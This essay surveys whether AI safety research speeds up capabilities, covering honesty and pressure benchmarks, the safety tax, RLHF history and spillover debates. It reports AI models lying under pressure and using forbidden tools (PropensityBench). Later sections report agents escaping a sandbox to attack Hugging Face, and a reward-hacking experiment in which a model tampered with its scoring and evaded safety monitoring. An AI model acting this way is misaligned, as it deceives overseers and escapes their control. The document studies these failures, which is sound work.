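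Safety may not be a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models similarly, while pairs of benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content frequently had correlations near or below zero. According to the study, this needn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias can have many dimensions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found that, among nine benchmarks that don't track capability, many were barely correlated with one another, though three jailbreak benchmarks agreed closely. A model can therefore get safer in one respect while another stays the same, and an average across benchmarks would hide this.

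### Knowing the rules and keeping them

People who fear advanced AI worry more about what models will do under pressure than about what they know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are true, separately from honesty, which is whether the model sticks to those beliefs under pressure. Researchers first establish what a model believes by asking it a factual question several times, in different neutral wordings. Then they give it a reason to say something else, and count its statement as a lie if it contradicts the earlier answers.

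On an honesty benchmark covering 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with correlations of 87.3% and −59.9% respectively. GPT-4o's later reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, so the scoring isn't arbitrary.

But part of the negative figure may come from the method. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the benchmark doesn't count a lie, because the model has no clear belief to contradict. Larger models were consistent more often, so more of their answers could be counted as lies. This probably doesn't explain the whole figure, but it makes the result stronger evidence that size doesn't make models honest than that it makes them dishonest.

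*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether an agent will use a dangerous tool when the safe one fails. In each scenario, the agent has a task, a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent is told that the error isn't its fault. It then receives up to twelve messages from increasingly senior people, who put it under increasing pressure over things like deadlines or money. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent eventually uses the forbidden tool.

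The average was 46.9%. When researchers asked whether the forbidden tools were allowed, the models almost always said no. So the models didn't fail for lack of understanding, and capabilities research that improved their understanding would not have fixed the problem.

More capable models had a slightly greater tendency to misuse the tools, but the correlation was very weak, at about 10%. The study measured general capability using a public ranking based on users' votes. Without pressure, some stronger models behaved better than weaker ones. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios, compared with about 57.8% for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong model, gave in quickly once the pressure began, while the older GPT-4o held out for longer. Good behaviour in ordinary conditions was a poor guide to behaviour under pressure, which is where the risk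 lies.

### Average and worst cases

Leo Gao's claim that average and worst-case performance compete has earlier support in image recognition. An attacker can make a classifier mistake one object for another by very slightly changing the pixels of a photograph. Developers can make a classifier more resistant by training it on such altered images, but it then often becomes less accurate on normal ones.

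*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) explains how this could happen with an artificial example. A classifier has to guess a label from one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each only slightly related to the label. By pooling the weak clues, it can be right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can alter every clue slightly can make all the weak ones favor the wrong label, and the classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

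The study proves that a trade-off between accuracy on normal cases and accuracy under attack is unavoidable in the example. If a classifier is wrong on a share δ of normal cases, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ (19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05). A classifier that is wrong on 5% of normal cases can be up to 95% accurate under attack. If its developers reduce the errors to 1%, the limit falls to 19%, and a classifier that makes no errors on normal cases is always wrong under attack.

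Real classifiers showed a similar pattern. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) describes an experiment with 18 network designs for recognising photographs, in which the more accurate designs were more vulnerable. But Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, pointed out that people recognise objects accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes. They attributed the trade-off to an inexact definition of an adversarial change, and showed that under a modified definition a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The trade-off therefore holds for certain problems and ways of learning, but not for every intelligent system.

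General improvement helps a model with hard cases that nobody designed to defeat it, but helps much less, if at all, against an opponent who adapts. When Ren and colleagues compared vision models, accuracy on normal photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on a fixed collection of naturally confusing ones, but −41.8% with resistance to attacks computed for the specific model being tested.

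Researchers can test this experimentally by letting the same language model reason for longer before it answers, which makes it better at difficult tasks without new safety training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. There were important exceptions, but this is better evidence for entanglement than any of the correlations, because the model and its training stayed the same and something that improves average performance also improved the worst case.

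Later work by Wu and Xiang (2025), *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, limits this finding. They found that smaller open models benefit too, but only when attackers can't see the intermediate reasoning. When attackers can see it, more reasoning makes the model less robust. This complicates Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for readable plans in language agents, since text that helps a supervisor may also help an attacker. A developer can show the reasoning to its own staff and hide it from users, but Wu and Xiang note that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and that models that use tools while reasoning remain exposed.

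*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, extra reasoning amplifies the effect of earlier safety work but is a poor substitute for it. An engineer who makes reasoning more efficient would then have a positive s at a company that trains its models to withstand attacks, and perhaps an s near zero at a company that doesn't.

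### What reasoning training did to safety, and the reverse

Teaching a model to reason is different from giving it more time to reason. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an open model after reasoning training and again after safety training. They compared a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training that model on worked solutions to hard problems. They then made two versions of s1.1-32B by training it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version learned to refuse after a short, fixed line of reasoning, and the other after long reasoning about the request. They measured each model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

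| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.31% | 30.8% |

The second row is about the most direct test of capabilities work in these studies. Researchers made a model more capable without doing anything for its safety, and it gave harmful answers more than three times as often. Harmful answers also increased, though by less, in two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. On these results, s for reasoning training would be negative unless someone restored the lost safety.

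The experiment shows what happens when nobody attends to safety during training. The same need not happen with commercial developers, who can mix in safety examples. "Harmful" is also a broad term, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with the reasoning model working out a Spanish swear word. After training on long refusals, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. Some of the questions are surely more serious, but an increase in harmful answers in this broad sense is weak evidence about catastrophes.

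The last two rows show the alignment tax, usually called the safety tax in research on reasoning models. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as J₀ − J₁, or zero if that is negative, where J₀ and J₁ are a model's reasoning performance before and after safety training. Training on the short refusals lowered performance by 30.91 points and left the model worse at reasoning than it had been at the start. Training on the long refusals lowered it by 7.09 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. For another model, LIMO32B, long refusals lowered accuracy on GPQA by about eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

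An earlier finding suggested that alignment training makes models perform worse (the "alignment tax") only if they have fewer than about 10 billion parameters. These models were three times that size and some still performed much worse, so size can't be the whole explanation. The training method also seems to matter a lot.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training reduced reasoning accuracy because the training text was written by another model or a person. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With the original short refusals, its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten ones, it fell only to 48.7%, while the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On two other sets of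 examples, the rewritten versions preserved safety about as well as the originals did and left accuracy at 42.3% and 44.1%. The loss of accuracy was smaller each time but still considerable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that methods for reducing the safety tax still left a slight loss of performance.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) comes closest to finding that safety training doesn't reduce a model's reasoning ability. Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the weights as they are and adds a small correction to some of them. In its simplest form, the correction to a whole table of weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so the training can disturb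 very little else. Xue and Mirzasoleiman guessed that refusing harmful requests is simple enough to fit into such a correction, and that reasoning is not.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The small corrections made the models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The smallest model improved, while the larger ones lost a little on some tests. If this holds for larger models, refusal training causes almost no loss of performance, and a company can't use that loss as a reason to skip it. But the method worked less well on a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The researchers also left jailbreaks out of their tests, saying that resisting them usually takes further defences. Their method limits the loss of performance from teaching a model to refuse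 plain requests for something harmful, which is a much easier task than keeping it honest under pressure or robust against an attacker who adapts.

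## How much does safety research advance capabilities?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research that made AI systems more useful. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics think those researchers hastened the danger they were trying to prevent. If RLHF advanced capabilities a great deal, it was worth developing only if it also advanced safety a great deal.

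### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to guess the next word in web pages and books, which isn't the same as answering a question. If someone asks it for the capital of Peru, it may respond with more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to thousands of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings. Finally, the tuned GPT-3 answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring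 answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%. Training changes the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read, so the method needs little human labour. But the reward model has learned what looks good to the contractors, so a sufficiently capable model could score well by misleading them.

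The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

If capabilities work includes getting the same results with far less computing power, this was capabilities work, even though an alignment team did it. It let a company satisfy its customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size. But RLHF didn't give the small model the large one's knowledge. It mostly made it easier for users to get at what a model had already learned. The comparison also measured contractors' preferences on prompts typical of OpenAI's customers, and nearly half of those prompts asked the model to write something. On some standard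 tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF made the models worse until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the last stage of training.

The safety gains mostly concerned everyday failures. When a task required the model to use only the text it was given, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt told it to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. None of these results is evidence about whether a much more capable system would deceive its developers.

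### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards aligning very capable AI systems. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't easily judge the consequences of everything a very capable system does, and he wanted to develop methods in which AI systems would help them. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to had little interest in these deeper problems, because they thought learning from human judgements was impractical for more basic reasons, such as expense. In 2017 he and his colleagues at OpenAI got it to work on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to language models, at first for narrow tasks like summarising text.

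ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Since then, researchers have found simpler ways to use the same kind of data. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes several. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only a judgement of whether each answer is desirable. Developers also replace some human judges with AI systems, and they train reasoning models with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Human preferences remain useful where no such check exists, for example in deciding how blunt an answer should be. RLHF in the broad sense is now routine in making commercial models, though much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from checkable rewards.

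### How far did RLHF hasten progress?

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered more. He made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

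A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for much longer but had caused far less excitement. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT was easy to use and designed for the public, while GPT-3 was designed for software developers. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

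Two OpenAI models from that time allow a rough comparison between RLHF and imitation. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the models may have differed in other ways, including their training data, so the difference in quality doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Average quality may also be the wrong measure, because a company might refuse to release a chatbot over a few appalling answers. If RLHF mainly prevents those, it could matter a lot commercially while barely changing the average.

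The critic saw support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot that the critic considered commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF lacked some of its faults. As long as we don't know how Microsoft trained Sydney, the example is weak evidence.

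Both sides eventually estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of AGI. The critic estimated that it had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI, in a year when the total was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the whole release of ChatGPT had probably brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment does, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF alone brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

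These are guesses by people who had argued about RLHF for years, and nobody has a good way to check them. They still narrow the dispute, because even the critic put ChatGPT's c at under four months, and Christiano put it at under one. But neither estimated an s for RLHF, so we can't tell from their figures whether it did more good than harm.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that the harm of RLHF has to be weighed against its benefits. He seems right, but his answer also limits the benefits he can claim. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, his team is responsible for only a year of its benefits and harms.

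### Do small gains compound?

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that few researchers had worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, so nobody should assume they would quickly have found an idea that looks obvious in retrospect. Even if they would have, he thought a small early gain could make a catastrophe happen much sooner, because progress builds on itself. He illustrated this with two exponential curves, one of which starts slightly higher and reaches the danger level much earlier.

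Commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind pointed out that the "small" gain in the picture is worth a third to a half of all the time left. Exponential growth doesn't support Miotti's argument either. Under exponential growth, a project that raises capability by 1% saves exactly the time the field would have taken to grow by 1%. If capability doubles every six months, that is about two and a half days, whether the project happens now or in ten years.

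Early gains matter more if growth is faster than exponential, as another participant suggested it might be. For example, if dC/dt = kC², C becomes infinite on a date T years away. Raising C by 1% brings that date forward by about 1% of T, which is five weeks if T is ten years but only one week if T is two. No real quantity becomes infinite, but a formula like this could be roughly right for a period in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. Miotti's conclusion might therefore be true, but his curves are not evidence for it.

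Christiano had also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, a gap between what existing models could do and what people had got them to do. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt when they caught up. He later gave an example in which progress speeds up by a year now, but AGI arrives only half a year sooner because building chips and training researchers still takes time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, when systems are more dangerous and safety research is more useful. If time is worth twice as much later, the gain offsets the loss.

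Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than people would think if they ignored overhangs. Miotti objected that closing an overhang is just discovering capabilities sooner. That is true, but it doesn't answer the claim that discovering them sooner may slow progress later. He is more persuasive when he asks for strong evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety, since companies will pay well for work that such an argument excuses. The DeepMind researcher replied that many alignment researchers feel the opposite pressure, from friends and colleagues who disapprove of capabilities work.

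Christiano's estimate for safety research as a whole was also low. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to side effects on capabilities, he thought they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, while the same number of extra capabilities researchers might speed it up by 3%. Safety researchers would have less effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress, and both effects are small because progress also depends on computing power. He thought people worried about AI had accelerated progress considerably by training GPT-3, but they did that deliberately, so it was capabilities work, not a side effect of safety research.

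### Other safety research with spillover

**Process supervision** rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and rewarding only the answer may teach it to do so again. Rewarding the steps should encourage reasoning that people can follow and approve of. In 2023, OpenAI researchers compared the two methods on competition mathematics problems. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for about 78% of the problems, compared with about 72% for the one trained on final answers. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics.

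However, the method did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried rewarding individual steps while developing its model R1, and that the benefit was too small to justify the extra computing. It's often hard to define a step, let alone judge whether it is right. DeepSeek instead trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Process supervision improved capabilities in a test, but its effect on frontier models was probably smaller than the test suggested.

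**Interpretability** could help capabilities researchers the way debugging tools help programmers. When Nate Soares, of MIRI, asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI and suggested trying to understand existing systems instead, a commenter replied that the two can't be cleanly separated. Engineers in other fields wouldn't build anything so complicated without tools for seeing what goes wrong inside it, and a tool good enough to reveal a dangerous motive would presumably reveal ordinary faults too.

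Another participant challenged the commenter to name one major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. The best candidate was Hyena, a 2023 design for language models. Researchers at Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a model that detect a repeating sequence and predict that it will continue as before. If "Ada" came before "Lovelace" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Designers of alternatives to the standard architecture used small tests of this kind of recall to find what their models lacked. Hyena's designers reported that it matched a standard model's quality with 20% less training compute. Interpretability helped with the design, but so did a lot of other research. A 20% reduction in one experiment is also far from a decisive influence on frontier models.

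**Scalable oversight** helps people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to point out mistakes in computer code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases. Better criticism improves human judgements, which makes RLHF safer and more effective. But a company can also use the same model to train better programmers or find bugs for paying customers. When such methods succeed, spillover is almost unavoidable, because any method that identifies better answers can be used to train a model to produce them. Christiano had expected these methods to start working on models about two orders of magnitude smaller than they did, which suggests that safety researchers can't predict well when their methods will become useful.

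Other safety research seems to have had little or no effect on capabilities. For example, some researchers develop ways to detect "trojans", which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. The model behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. A good detector helps a company identify models it shouldn't trust, but it doesn't make any model better at reasoning or programming. Similarly, training image classifiers to resist tiny malicious changes to images usually makes them less accurate on ordinary photographs. So the spillover from RLHF doesn't show that all safety research substantially advances capabilities.

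### Safety as a reason to release

Research that leaves a model's abilities unchanged can still speed up progress by making the model easier to sell, as a filter for dangerous requests may do. Christiano made this point about robustness and honesty research in general. Companies hesitate to deploy systems that fail unpredictably or confidently state falsehoods. A successful product also attracts competitors.

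Those who want safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities accept that safety research can advance them, but consider the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same objection would count against even warning people about AI, since warnings can attract investment to it. They are probably right about most projects. Their view is less convincing for a safeguard without which a company couldn't release its model at all, because a modest piece of research may then determine whether the company has a product.

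Christiano would rather people objected to the hype than to the research that makes products viable. Well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot, which it used for research without drawing much public attention. Christiano attributes much of the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI's choice to release it free to everyone. But a researcher at a commercial lab can't count on her employer to show Anthropic's restraint, and she would be unwise to disclaim responsibility for what it will obviously do with her work.

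One researcher quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on AI careers, notes that even a pure safety gain may be dangerous if it hides evidence of a deeper problem or persuades a company to deploy a model that had been too risky. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests might lead to more harm than no filter if the company would not have released the model without it.

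### Who uses the research?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues that no technical advance in safety is beneficial in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. An AI system that reliably does what its users want will also help them build a more dangerous AI system, as coding assistants now do. He thinks that alignment research almost always brings powerful AI closer. But he also thinks faster progress could make people safer in some circumstances, so he doesn't conclude that the research is bad. He was pleased, for example, that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly enough for the public to get used to it. He advises researchers to work out how people will apply their ideas.

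Nielsen (2025) is more pessimistic. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, is the power it would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. If there is a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus, an ASI could find it for anyone who asked. Aligned systems might refuse to help, but armies and open-source developers may well want systems with fewer restrictions, and the techniques for building aligned systems make those easier to build too. Nielsen also cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more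 helpful for obtaining pandemic agents.

If this is correct, alignment research has a c above zero and an s near zero for the danger that worries Nielsen most. The argument depends on unrestricted systems being available soon after aligned ones. If only a few companies could build an ASI for some years, and theirs were aligned, they might use that time to develop vaccines and secure the laboratories that synthesise DNA. Nielsen's argument is also limited to misuse. It gives no reason to neglect alignment if systems might seize power on their own, since they could do that without exotic new weapons, for example by taking over robots and infrastructure that people already rely on.

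Another argument is that, without regulation, better safety research could leave the most reckless company in front. Cautious labs would adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless labs would ignore them and pull ahead. The reckless labs' more capable systems would then attract more investment and help build their successors, widening the lead. The argument's proponent considers the claim that caution slows labs down one of its weaker premises, and whether it holds depends on the method. A safeguard that takes months of testing will slow a lab down, but RLHF made products better and spread through the whole industry.

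This means critics can't easily object that the same technique both speeds up AI progress and puts cautious labs at a disadvantage. If a method makes models more useful, reckless labs will adopt it too, which speeds everyone up but also makes those labs' models somewhat safer. If it greatly reduces performance, it may put cautious labs at a disadvantage, but it hardly speeds up progress. Methods that neither reduce performance much nor add much capability avoid most of both problems. An example would be a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests without weakening its reasoning, provided the training also withstood attempts to undo it.

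### Can researchers contain the spillover?

Researchers can limit spillover by choosing projects that cause little of it. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who work on AI safety, recommend research that improves safety without improving general capabilities such as reasoning, planning or efficient learning. *Safety and General Capabilities* likewise advises researchers to watch for such side effects. Advocates of this approach think measurements should determine whether a technique has them. A team can test a model's safety and general ability before and after applying the technique.

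Dividing a safety goal into parts sometimes helps a team avoid advancing capabilities. A team that wants a "truthful" model, for example, might work on its accuracy, its calibration or its honesty. Only accuracy is plainly a capability, so the team could work on the other two. Before-and-after tests measure only what a technique does to the model being tested. They wouldn't have shown that work on induction heads would help someone design a new architecture, and they don't measure the effect on sales.

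Christiano also objects to choosing projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities. Suppose one project has an s of 1 and a c of 0, while another that takes the same effort has an s of 10 and a c of 1. The first has the better ratio but does much less for safety. He would instead compare projects by s − Xc, where X is the harm from advancing capabilities by a month, measured in months of safety progress. The second project is better as long as X is less than 9. He also guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety research by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get less out of each.

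This is a strong argument against a rule of zero spillover, but it depends on estimates that safety researchers have an incentive to bias in their own favour. A researcher who enjoys her project will easily believe that its s is 10. It would help if she had to defend the estimate to someone outside her team. One respondent to 80,000 Hours gives similar advice about alignment projects that might remove a bottleneck to AGI. They expect that most such projects should go ahead, since a single project that isn't trying to advance capabilities will rarely matter much compared with the many that are.

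The other way to limit spillover is secrecy. Another respondent opposes publishing capabilities advances, releasing models and code, or even drawing attention to impressive results, writing, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." A third accepts some capabilities research if the team works in private, understands the danger and can hold back an unsafe system, but warns that teams tend to promise future secrecy while publishing enough clues for others to follow them.

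How much secrecy delays progress depends on how soon others would have the same idea. Miotti believes a small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew about chain-of-thought prompting for years before AI companies adopted it, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano doubts this, because the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and researchers in several labs had already discussed it. He makes a similar point about RLHF, and thinks it is unrealistic to hope that a dangerous method will go unused because nobody has thought of it. Secrecy is more likely to work for a discovery that is hard to make and has an immediate use.

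Keeping results inside a frontier lab also doesn't stop that lab from using them. If its safety team finds a cheaper way to train models and tells only colleagues, the company still benefits when it trains its next model, though its competitors don't. A respondent who is fairly relaxed about capabilities jobs thinks a researcher whose insight would bring AGI six months closer should probably not tell even her employer.

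Secrecy also harms safety research. Other labs can't adopt a safeguard they have never heard of, and outsiders can't look for its flaws. If OpenAI had kept InstructGPT secret, other companies might have taken longer to make useful assistants, but independent researchers would also have had less chance to discover how human feedback can teach a model to flatter or mislead. It makes sense to decide separately whether to publish each result of a project. A team that discovers a new form of deception in a model, and also finds a way to halve the cost of training, can publish the finding about deception and keep the training method private. This works only if others can reproduce the finding without the method, and if the team's employer is willing to give up some credit and publicity.

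## Does safety research need more capable models?

Some researchers defend capabilities work by arguing that safety research can't get far without it. Some failures occur only in fairly capable models, so nobody can study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods also need AI assistants good enough to judge other models' answers or run experiments. If these researchers are right, an engineer who helps produce better models sooner also brings safety results sooner, even if she never thinks about safety.

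One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks that much of the work most likely to speed up AGI, such as making large models more efficient to train, may help safety research. Better models would make it more practical to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and perhaps to study models that have picked up goals their developers never intended. But the expert says people disagree strongly about how far in advance of AGI anyone can usefully study such goals. Much of today's alignment research, including theory and interpretability, doesn't depend on better models.

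### Failures that appear only in capable models

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test of hacking skills, its agents had broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. Researchers couldn't have studied this behaviour in GPT-3 because it wasn't capable of hacking.

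Anthropic suspected that its training was part of the cause. If a task used in reinforcement learning is easier to cheat at than to solve, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on the possible consequences. The company deliberately trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger Claude models, on 80 of its real training environments (sets of tasks) in which models had cheated or could have. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which resembled the summer's incidents. Another language model made up the result of every action, so the model being tested could not damage anything real.

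The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own scoring, give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic reran the hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several models it had already released, and none of them misbehaved as badly. Anthropic concluded that a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task.

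Weaker models can learn to cheat too. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much earlier model, tended to cheat. But a weak model can't carry out an attack on a company's servers, so researchers with only weak models would have had to guess how serious the cheating could become. The experiment is good evidence that some safety research needs capable models, but weaker evidence that safety research needs models more capable than today's, because Anthropic already sold models of this class. The main reason outside researchers couldn't have run the experiment is that they didn't have the 80 faulty environments.

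New models can also make existing safety methods less useful. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe, and said that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president similarly warned in November that even a system designed to do what people intend could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. So a more capable model gives researchers new failures to study, but it may also take more work to control.

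A developer can sometimes make a model more capable and better behaved at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and gave models a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra, a more capable model, never tried. OpenAI designed and ran this test, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere. The company credits the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, which suggests that much of the work began before the incident and on weaker models.

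### AI systems as safety researchers

Capable models might also do much of the safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. Each then proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing its results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

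A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, or (new result − old result)/(perfect result − old result). A method that raises a model's honesty from 40% to 70% scores 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of their product. If a method scores 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent gained nothing by fixing only the easy cases. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

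For each of the ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Their methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the fault in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they covered seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

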